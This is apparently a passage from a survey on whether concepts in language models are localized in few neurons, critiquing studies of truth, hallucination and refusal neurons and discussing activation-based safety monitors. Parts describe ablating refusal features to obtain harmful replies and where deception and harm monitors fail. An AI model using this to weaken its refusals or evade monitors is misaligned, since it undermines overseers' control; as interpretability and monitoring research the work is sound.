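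Sorting units into groups by a noisy measurement can also create a false effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on a population of neurons. If the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to become more active and the active ones quieter. This happens because each neuron's first measurement was partly due to chance, and the same chance variation doesn't recur in the second.

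The usual remedy is held-out selection, in which researchers choose units on one part of the data and score them on another. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, used this because it searched 1,089 locations for the best one. It chose locations using three prompt templates and scored them on a fourth. Separately, it chose locations on half of the data and scored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. It also shuffled the labels repeatedly, recorded the best score at any location each time, and compared the real best score with these to account for the search across locations.

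Interventions need a different control, a random set of units. If ablating 50 chosen neurons changes a behaviour, ablating 50 random ones should not. Purely random neurons are a weak control, as random weights were in the pruning study, so the control neurons should come from the same layers as the chosen ones and be about as active.

### Truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, took several of these precautions. They looked for neurons that support true answers in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly.

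For each neuron, the researchers moved its activation in 20 steps from a baseline to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of each answer. A candidate neuron had to contribute more to the true answer than to the false one and be among the most influential neurons on at least 40% of the questions. The researchers chose candidates on half the questions and tested them on the other half, with a Bonferroni correction.

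They then set the surviving neurons to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent on TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50, and on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA before | Random set zeroed | Truth neurons zeroed | MMLU before | MMLU, truth neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
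| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

The chosen sets of neurons lowered TruthfulQA accuracy in every model, while random sets of the same size had no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, a set of 37 neurons out of hundreds of thousands lowered accuracy by almost 19 points.

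However, the appendix describes a circular step that splitting the data cannot fix. The researchers set the influence threshold separately for each model, starting at 20% of the strongest neuron's influence. They adjusted it until zeroing the neurons made a noticeable difference without stopping the model from following instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% to 25%. The researchers therefore used an accuracy drop both to choose the set and as the main evidence for it, and they did not tune the random sets this way. The number of neurons also depends on the threshold, so finding 35 in one model and 655 in another is weak evidence of which has the sparser code.

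The statistical test is also flawed because it treats ten runs over the same questions, with the answers in different orders, as ten independent measurements. These runs show that the result doesn't depend on answer order, but not that it would hold for new questions. For OLMo 2 7B, the drop was only 1.4 points, and the unmodified model was already close to guessing.

It is also unclear whether these neurons encode truth. OLMo 2 7B lost almost all of its ability on MMLU. The researchers see the losses on other benchmarks as evidence that the neurons encode truth in general, but damage to the ability to answer multiple-choice questions would cause the same losses. Llama's score of 43% is below chance, so the model either became more likely to choose false answers than true ones or sometimes failed to give a valid letter.

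### Why a sparse probe picks so few neurons

Another common method trains a probe on all the neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method to find neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They measured each neuron's contribution as a share of its layer's output and trained a probe to predict which answers were false.

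The probe minimizes its prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λΣ|*w*ᵢ|, where *w*ᵢ is the weight on neuron *i* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 100 neurons carry identical copies of one signal and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is λ whether one neuron has all the weight or each of the 100 has 0.01, so it doesn't favor spreading the weight. Real copies are never quite identical, and the one that happens to fit the sample best tends to get most of the weight, so a different copy may get it in another sample.

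Unlike an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, λΣ*w*ᵢ², is smaller when the weight is spread over many neurons. One neuron with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of λ, but 100 neurons with weights of 0.01 each give only 0.01λ, so the probe uses all of them. A short list from an L1 probe therefore shows that a few neurons are enough to read the signal, but not how many others carry it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues' probe detected false trivia answers with 70% accuracy using about nine neurons, compared with 56% for the same number of random neurons. Across six models, the random sets scored between 56% and 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the signal must be widely available among neurons. The neurons selected in Llama also failed to generalize to questions about things that don't exist, scoring 43% while the random ones scored 51%.

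The researchers chose the penalty strength partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Preserving trivia accuracy was therefore another selection criterion, much as the accuracy drop was for truth neurons.

### Are there hallucination neurons?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, with 348,160 neurons each. They used questions from general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and web searches (NQ-Open). The probe again predicted which answers were false. For Gemma, the probability that it ranked a false answer above a true one was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedicine and 0.63 on web searches.

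They then checked whether other neurons could have served as well as the chosen ones. They counted how many of the chosen neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set, refitted the probe on five random resamples of the data, and compared the neurons selected under an L1 penalty with the top neurons under an L2 penalty. They measured the overlap between two refits as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set.

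| Questions | Neurons chosen | With a close match outside the set | Average overlap between refits | Also at the top under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons. The lists aren't arbitrary, but a different sample of the same questions would replace about four neurons in each. This may be because 19 of the 22 neurons had a near substitute, judging by the correlations. It would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also have a near substitute.

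Testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on gives more direct evidence of redundancy. The lists for web searches and biomedicine had no neurons in common, yet the probe trained on web searches scored 0.81 on biomedical questions, so different neurons must carry some of the same information. The lists for trivia and biomedicine did share four neurons, whereas lists drawn at random would share almost none.

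The causal evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Suppressing Gemma's neurons lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The reported test (*p* < 0.001) compares suppression with no intervention, so it doesn't show that the chosen neurons matter more than random ones. The drop is also odd, because suppressing a cause of false answers should not produce more of them. The model may have become more cautious and refused more often, since refusals were scored as wrong, but accuracy alone doesn't separate refusals from false answers.

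Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour and localizing it are separate claims, and their data support this. The probes detect a real signal, but the listed neurons are only some of the neurons that carry it.

One way to handle instability is to keep only the neurons that are selected in many refits. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons behind invented references in Qwen2.5 32B in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They fitted a probe with both L1 and L2 penalties on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. Out of 1.77 million neurons, this left between 30 and 224 for each part of a citation, such as the title or the authors. No neurons met the threshold when the labels were shuffled.

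Requiring a neuron to be selected in at least 60% of fits protects well against false positives, but it can miss redundant neurons. If three near-copies are each selected in a third of the fits, none reaches 60%, and all three are rejected even though they carry the signal.

The intervention in that study also shows how a noisy control can mislead. Suppressing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76% to 83%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 60%. Suppressing a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million should hardly change accuracy. Each condition used only about 100 references, so the standard error of each accuracy is around 4 points. The 7-point gain over the unmodified model could easily be due to chance, and comparing with the random set instead makes the gain look like 23 points.

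### A selection method with a statistical guarantee

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, avoid probes when selecting neurons, and test each one separately. They recorded activations at the last token of 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 exam questions from MMLU. They count the two input branches of each MLP neuron separately, which makes 917,504 candidates in Llama 3.1 8B. The selection has four steps:

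1. Keep neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones.
2. Test each difference, with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05.
3. Drop neurons whose average on exam questions lies more than halfway from their ordinary average to their harmful one, since these probably matter for general tasks.
4. Rank the rest by the probability that a random harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a random ordinary one, and take the top 1,000 or 2,500.

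The defense holds the chosen neurons at the average values they take on harmful prompts, which makes the model refuse. The next table compares this way of choosing neurons with a probe-based one in Llama 3.1 8B, with the neurons held fixed on every request. Attack success is the share of jailbreak attempts that worked, and answer quality is a score out of 10.

| Selection | Neurons | Attack success | Answer quality | Harmless requests refused |
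|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| Probe, loose threshold | 17,234 | 0.1% | 3.15 | 22.5% |
| Tripwire, 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
| Tripwire, 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |

The attacks and harmless requests used in the evaluation came from different collections than the selection prompts, so the evaluation isn't circular. Holding 1,000 neurons fixed was enough to block nearly all the attacks. But the probe-based sets were at least four times as large as either of the others, so any advantage of the smaller sets in the table could come from better selection or from holding fewer neurons fixed. The comparison also lacks a random set of 1,000 neurons held fixed in the same way.

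In the main version of the defence, a small classifier first decides whether a request is harmful, and the defence intervenes on the model's neurons only if it is. With 2,500 neurons, answer quality is 6.48 with the classifier and 4.85 without it. Much of the defence's reported ability to preserve answer quality therefore comes from the classifier rather than from precise neuron selection.

The guarantee only limits the share of neurons that don't differ at all between the harmful and ordinary prompts. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that almost every neuron differs, so the test can exclude very few. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic and style, and a neuron that tracks either would pass. The ranking therefore determines most of the selection. The researchers fixed its cutoff in advance, so the figure of 2,500 is not an estimate of how many safety neurons exist.

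An effect size would be more informative than the false-discovery rate. With 200 prompts in each set, the best of 917,504 neurons that can't distinguish the sets would still reach a ranking score of about 0.64 by chance, if the neurons were independent. The lowest score among the chosen neurons would show how far they exceed that level.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that attributes a concept to a small set of units should report:

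- how many independent inputs it used, and the lowest response rate they could reveal (about 3/*n*);
- how many candidate units it searched, and what it counted as one;
- the spread of selectivity over all units, including silent ones, with hit rates as well as false alarms;
- which data it used to choose the units, to set each threshold and to score the result;
- how it corrected for multiple tests, and how many units pass with shuffled labels;
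- how much the set changes with new samples, random seeds and datasets;
- how well a second search does after removing the first set;
- the effect of random sets matched for size, layer and activity, with a direct test of the difference that treats questions, rather than repeated runs, as the independent observations.

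## What interventions show about localization

A neuron can meet every statistical test for a harm detector and still not affect what the model does. Later layers may not use it, or they may get the same information from somewhere else. Interventions can reveal this, but different kinds measure different things, and confusing them can make a concept look much more or much less concentrated than it is.

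### Information that the model doesn't use

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A layer writes a yes-or-no value *y* into two coordinates, so its activation is (*y*, *y*), and a probe happens to read the first one. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the model's behaviour doesn't show whether the model needs *y*. Behaviour stays the same if later layers use the second coordinate and collapses if they use the first, even though *y* is still available.

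In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleting a probe's direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, and a new probe recovered the deleted information. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to delete up to 100 directions. This reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random sets of the same number of directions. The control is not quite fair, because Jiang matched the random sets only for number, and a probe's direction usually carried tens of times as much activity as a random one.

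In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, which has a direction that separates true from false statements almost perfectly. When they told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, deleting the whole direction changed 18% of its answers. They then removed SAE features in sets of 16.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
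|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Aligned with the probe, and the output is sensitive to them | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading on real statements | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as the features in the second row, but changed half as many answers. A feature can point in the probe's direction but rarely be active, which is why taking activity into account, as in the third row, worked much better.

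Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the parts of the activations that correspond to objects affected the model's count, even though probes could barely read the count from those parts. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the same parts, but changing them had little effect on the model's answer.

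### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set stops the behaviour while the rest of the model runs normally. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the normal contribution of the other components. The strict test is to ablate everything outside the set. A weaker test is to activate the set during a run that would not otherwise show the behaviour.

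Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, can test for necessity or sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying a unit's activation from a harmless request into a harmful one tests whether the unit is necessary for refusal, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. Ablation also tests necessity.

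Patching finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts. If the prompts are "Which country does Angela Merkel lead?" and "Which country does Joe Biden lead?", patching can locate the components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss those that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

The table applies both tests to two units that are on for harmful requests and off for harmless ones. In the middle column, the units are redundant, like units A and D in the earlier toy network.

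| Intervention | Model refuses if either unit is on | Model refuses only if both are on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off one unit on a harmful request | Still refuses | Stops refusing |
| Turn off both on a harmful request | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| Turn on one unit on a harmless request | Refuses | Still complies |
| Turn on both on a harmless request | Refuses | Refuses |

Removing either unit alone from the first network has no effect, so an effective number calculated from the single-unit effects would be undefined (0/0). In the second network, each unit alone seems to account for all the refusals, so their effects add up to 200%.

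A small ablation effect does not imply a small patching effect. Khemais (2026) proves this in general in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, for units that add their contributions to a score. Patching a unit changes the score in proportion to the difference between its values on two inputs, while ablating it changes the score in proportion to its value on one input, so either effect can be larger.

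Testing every pair of units would reveal this kind of redundancy, but the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Even that search would miss a behaviour with three interchangeable units.

### Backups that appear only after damage

Unlike the two units in the toy example, which are both active from the start, some real backups are dormant until another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) examines a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name, and the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 in log-odds. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual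 effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant unit in every single-unit measurement made on the intact model. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are gone. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

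They also removed 16 other trios of heads that matched the original trio in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. The ranking then fell to 40%, slightly below chance, so general damage to the model does not explain the result. However, the method requires researchers to already know the main components.

Some behaviours have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched again and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

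*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes similar problems in neuroscience. In monkeys, two brain areas can each trigger eye movements: the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. This resembles the first toy network. But when researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus with an anaesthetic, stimulating the frontal eye field often failed to move the eyes. The other pathway apparently needs time to take over.

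A language model's weights don't change during such a test, so if its later layers compensate, they do so immediately. Researchers can block this by holding later components at the values they had in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues did this to the heads their method had found, performance dropped sharply.

Interventions can also exaggerate a component's importance. Temporarily silencing the brain region Nif disrupts a zebra finch's song, yet birds whose Nif is destroyed recover within a day or two. Silencing Nif disturbs activity in a second region that produces the song, but that region readjusts after Nif is destroyed. Ablation in a language model can likewise give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

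How much the choice of replacement values matters depends on the measurement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that replacing activations with zeros or with averages gave nearly the same ranking of accuracy losses, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. By contrast, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by one common method. The circuit with the better usual score did worse on new examples in 24% of pairs when the replacement values came from other inputs, and in 46% when they were averages.

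### A few units can trigger what many normally produce

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) used light to activate chosen cells in the part of the mouse cortex that processes whisker touch. The mice had learned to lick for a reward whenever they detected the stimulation. They began to notice it when about 14 cells were active, and detection levelled off at about 37 cells.

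The experiment shows how little activity the rest of the brain can learn to detect. It does not show that a mouse normally feels a touch with 14 cells. The researchers chose cells because they responded well to the light, not because they had any particular role in touch. The mice had also trained for days on much stronger stimulation, and the threshold fell as they learned.

Steering has the same limitation. Adding a vector at one layer may be enough to make the model refuse, but refusal may normally have other causes or involve many other components. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful patch as evidence of a sufficient "control handle", which need not be necessary or unique. Steering can also use a larger value than the model ever produces by itself.

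### Comparing sparse features with a dense direction

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that the evidence that SAE features are localized controls depends heavily on the comparison used. Researchers often argue that the features are localized because switching off a small share of them changes a behaviour with little effect on the rest of the model.

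The test behaviour was refusal. One intervention switched off SAE features aligned with refusal at a single layer. The other, the dense baseline, shifted the activations along a refusal direction. The outcome measure was how often the model gave a harmful and coherent reply to requests it normally refuses.

The first comparison used interventions at strengths that had about the same effect on refusal, and measured their side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, the features did about as well as the dense baseline at a moderate strength. At a higher strength, they lowered accuracy by about 2 points more than the baseline did on general knowledge and 5 points more on school-level maths.

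Luo and colleagues next matched the interventions by the size of the change to the activations, and the features now seemed clearly more efficient. But the dense baseline spread the same total change thinly over every layer. They therefore added a baseline that acted only at the features' layer, and another that was also restricted to the subspace spanned by the features' directions. The table gives the rate of harmful, coherent replies with the features minus the rate with each baseline.

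| Relative size of change | Against all layers | Against the same layer | Against the same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| about 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| about 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

When both methods changed the same layer, the advantage reversed and the dense baseline did better than the sparse features. Every difference in the table except −0.006 is statistically clear. The apparent benefit of sparse features had come largely from concentrating the change at one layer. The dense baseline probably did better because its whole change lies along the refusal direction, while part of the features' combined change points in other directions.

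In Llama 3.1 8B, the features' advantage was much larger, at 0.30 to 0.38. In Gemma 2 27B, the features produced a higher rate of harmful, coherent replies (0.75 against 0.43) with less than half the change. But Luo and colleagues compared the features in these two models only with an all-layer baseline. In Gemma 2 9B, switching to the same-layer baseline moved the largest difference by 0.35, and a shift that large would erase most of the advantage in Llama. So it remains unknown whether sparse features are more efficient in these two models.

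The result also depended on whether refusal was being weakened or strengthened. Strengthening it enough to reduce harmful replies in Gemma 2 9B from 91% to 30% lowered maths accuracy by 3 points with the dense direction and by 19 points with the features.

### Damage that looks like an effect

An intervention can make a model's text incoherent and still be counted as a change in behaviour. When Luo and colleagues switched off 3,200 features in Gemma 2 9B, only 31% of the replies were coherent. An automated judge labelled some of the incoherent replies unsafe. One person read 30 of these, and all were degenerate text rather than harmful help. Counting only coherent replies removed this false signal.

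Turning off 1,600 features was not enough to make the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model carry out harmful requests. One judge rated 47.7% of replies as harmful and coherent, but a second judge, which checks whether a reply carries out the request, counted 0.8%. The two judges agreed much more closely on a dense intervention in the same model (42.3% and 36.3%), so the disagreement was specific to the feature intervention. Maths accuracy was also 44 to 50 points lower with the features off than with a dense change of the same size.

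Controls that use random features need similar care. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off 1,600 random features barely affected refusal but cut maths accuracy from 70% to 38%. In the 27B model, a random set with the same number of features as the chosen set changed the activations by only 0.02, compared with 0.28 for the chosen set, so the comparison could not show whether any change as large as 0.28 would have weakened refusal.

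### Effect against number of components

A single set of components gives one point: removing this many has this much effect. Measuring the effect for sets of many sizes gives a curve, which could serve as a causal measure of sparseness:

1. Rank the components by estimated importance on one collection of prompts.
2. On new prompts, ablate the top 1, 10, 100 and so on, and record what share of the behaviour disappears.
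3. Repeat with random sets matched for number, layer, activity and size of change.
4. Make a second curve by activating the top components during runs that lack the behaviour.

The first curve measures how many components the model depends on, and the second measures how many are enough to trigger the behaviour. If a few components are responsible for the behaviour, the curves would rise early and steeply, unlike those for the random sets.

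Researchers already use similar curves to compare search methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep a set of connections *C* and ablate the rest of a model *N*. They score the result as

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* measures the model's preference between two answers and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the set reproduces the full model's preference. They then calculate the area under the curve of this score against the share of connections kept.

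That area is a poor index of sparseness because the horizontal axis covers the whole model evenly. If a behaviour appeared suddenly at 200 of Llama's 458,752 neurons, the area would be 0.9996, and at 20,000 neurons it would still be 0.96. A logarithmic axis separates the two cases much better, giving areas of 0.59 and 0.24.

The logarithmic area also converts to a number of components, *K*:

log₁₀ *K* = Σ (extra share of the effect at size *k*) × log₁₀ *k*

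Suppose that removing the top 10 neurons eliminates 50% of refusals, removing 100 eliminates 90%, and removing 1,000 eliminates them all. The successive steps eliminate an additional 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of refusals, so log₁₀ *K* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.6, and *K* is about 40. If removing one neuron eliminated all refusals, *K* would be 1. Unlike an effective number calculated from activity, *K* does not count neurons that are active but don't affect the behaviour.

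Removing more features doesn't always increase the effect. Tiwari and colleagues removed features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to, starting with the most important. The share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones pushed the answers the other way. In Gemma 2 9B, harmful and coherent replies rose from 15% with 800 features turned off to 22% with 1,600, then fell to 9% with 3,200 as the text became incoherent. Researchers should calculate *K* only over the range where the output stays coherent and the effect is still rising, and report how much of the behaviour that range accounts for.

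The deletion curve also provides little evidence about a concept once deleting matched random sets of directions does serious damage. In one of Jiang's networks, which tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting 32 chosen directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%. Deleting 100 directions, in a layer with 128 dimensions, removed 93% if they were chosen and 59% if they were random.

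*K* also depends on the ranking, because a poor one places important components far down the list and makes a sparse behaviour look widely spread. Single ablations are especially unsuitable for ranking because they give both redundant units in the toy network a score of zero. Patching each unit into a harmless request would find them. There may also be more than one best set. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient sets of neurons in networks based on the wiring of real nervous systems, found alternative sets of 148 and 149 neurons that worked only under a looser standard of success. Reports of *K* should therefore state the search method and the standard of success.

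Comparing the activation and removal curves can reveal redundancy. If any one of ten units can trigger refusal alone, activating one is enough, but stopping refusal requires removing all ten. If refusal needs all ten at once, triggering it requires activating all ten, and removing any one stops it. The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement were both necessary and sufficient for nearly the whole effect, so few backup neurons are likely to exist outside the set.

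## What each answer implies for monitoring

A monitor checks requests or replies while a model is in use and flags any that look unsafe. A monitor that reads activations only needs them to contain information about the concept, even if the model doesn't use it. Each of the three views implies a different choice of monitor.

| View | Monitor | Multiplications per token | What a flag tells a reviewer | What goes wrong if the view is false |
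|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few neurons | Weighted sum of about 10 activations | 10 | Which neurons were active | It misses harm that other neurons carry |
| One direction | Projection of the residual stream | 4,096 | One score | It registers some forms of the concept only weakly |
| Many directions | Up to 100 probes, or a nonlinear classifier | up to about 410,000 | Many scores, or one that is hard to explain | It raises extra false alarms or learns incidental cues |

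The counts assume one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so even 100 probes add only about 0.005% to that. The difference in storage is larger. For a 900,000-token prompt, one layer's activations take up about 7 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while the activations of ten neurons take up 18 megabytes.

Monitors that use few units are easier to interpret but sometimes less accurate. For sycophancy in Gemma 2 models, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that a probe on SAE features was less accurate than one on the residual stream. But the SAE probe had a few large weights that a person could investigate, whereas the residual stream probe had thousands of small ones.

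A linear probe measures only one direction, even when its input is the whole activation vector. Using several directions separately requires either a nonlinear classifier or several probes, any one of which can trigger a flag.

Suppose deception has 16 equally common forms, each of which shifts activations by 4 standard deviations along its own perpendicular direction. Along the average of the 16 directions, each form shifts activations by only 4/√16 = 1 standard deviation. A monitor that uses this average and flags 1% of honest replies catches about 9% of lies. Sixteen probes, one per form, catch about 78%, even though each needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarms at 1%. If deception has only one form, a single probe along its direction catches 95%, while the 16 probes still catch 78%.

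### Averaging and shared noise

If each of *k* units rises by *s* on harmful requests and has independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, their average also rises by *s*, but the noise partly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of *σ*/√*k*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √*k* × *s*/*σ*, so averaging 100 units gives ten times the ratio of a single unit.

If the noise in every pair of units has a correlation of *ρ*, the ratio is instead

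(*s*/*σ*) × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

As *k* grows, this approaches (*s*/*σ*)/√*ρ*, the ratio for 1/*ρ* independent units. The table uses units with *s*/*σ* = 0.5.

| Units averaged | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

With normally distributed noise and a 1% false-alarm rate, one unit catches 3% of harmful requests, and 100 units with independent noise together catch 99.6%. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between units, they can't catch more than 23% together, however many there are.

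Neuroscientists have used this limit to explain why animals are not better at detecting weak stimuli. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes how single neurons often perform as well as the whole visual system, which is puzzling if the brain can average many of them. In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, stimulating cells with light raised their firing rates and reduced the correlations between them. The estimated ceiling on signal-to-noise rose by 20.1%, compared with 10.6% from the change in firing rates alone.

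*Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy* explains that shared noise caps accuracy only if part of it lies along the signal direction. A trained probe can subtract the rest. For example, suppose neuron A rises by 2 on harmful requests and by 3 on requests that contain code, while neuron B rises by 1 on code and does not respond to harm. A − 3B removes the effect of code. A search for harm neurons would discard B, although the monitor needs it.

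Recordings from macaque visual cortex fit this account. In *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, a readout that allowed for the noise showed no ceiling with about 100 neurons, while one that weighted neurons by their signal alone did. A ceiling might still appear with several thousand neurons.

### Watching a few neurons

The strongest recent results for small monitors are about tool-use mistakes. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two neurons were enough to predict that a model would fail to call a tool it needed, and 2 to 16 were enough to predict an unnecessary call. Detecting a call with wrong arguments took about 128 neurons.

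On a separate benchmark for judging whether a request needs a tool, 151 neurons in Qwen3 4B had a ranking score of 0.934, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe with 94,720 inputs. For the two decision errors, the researchers kept only prompts on which all eight sampled replies were right or all eight were wrong. This removes borderline cases, so performance in ordinary use would probably be lower.

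As with the hallucination neurons, a short list of neurons does not show that the code is sparse. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers, detected the failures almost as well, even when they had only a few dozen neurons.

A curve of average accuracy against the number of randomly chosen neurons would be less informative than results for individual neurons. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* shows that such a curve rises smoothly even if only one neuron in 50 is informative, because larger sets are more likely to include an informative one. Someone designing a monitor should therefore also examine neurons individually.

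A small monitor can also track the wrong concept. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used successful jailbreak prompts to compare a probe on refusal features with a dense probe. The dense probe grouped these prompts with plain harmful requests. The paper treats this as a failure because the model had not refused them, but a monitor for harm should group them that way.

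### Detecting harm from safe examples

A probe that learns from labelled attacks may miss a new kind of attack. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, instead modelled safe replies and flagged anything unusual. Their method relies on "local sparsity", the idea that similar inputs activate much the same small set of SAE features. The simpler of their two versions has four steps:

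1. Record the activation at the last token of about 206,000 safe replies, and train an SAE with 16,384 features on them.
2. Sort the safe replies into 50 to 200 clusters with similar feature activations.
3. Keep the 25 to 400 features that are active most often on safe replies.
4. Find the cluster nearest to a new reply, and add up the differences between the reply's kept features and the cluster's averages.

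The researchers tested six models on harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen and eight kinds of attack from HarmBench. The table compares their method with a Gaussian mixture, which models safe activations as overlapping bell-shaped clusters without an SAE, and with a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples.

| Model | Ranking score, local features | Gaussian mixture | Labelled probe | Caught at 5% false alarms, local features | Labelled probe |
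|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 28.7% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 94.2% |

In Llama 3 8B, the method had a ranking score of 0.937 but caught fewer than half of the unsafe replies at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a high ranking score does not guarantee that a monitor will catch most unsafe replies.

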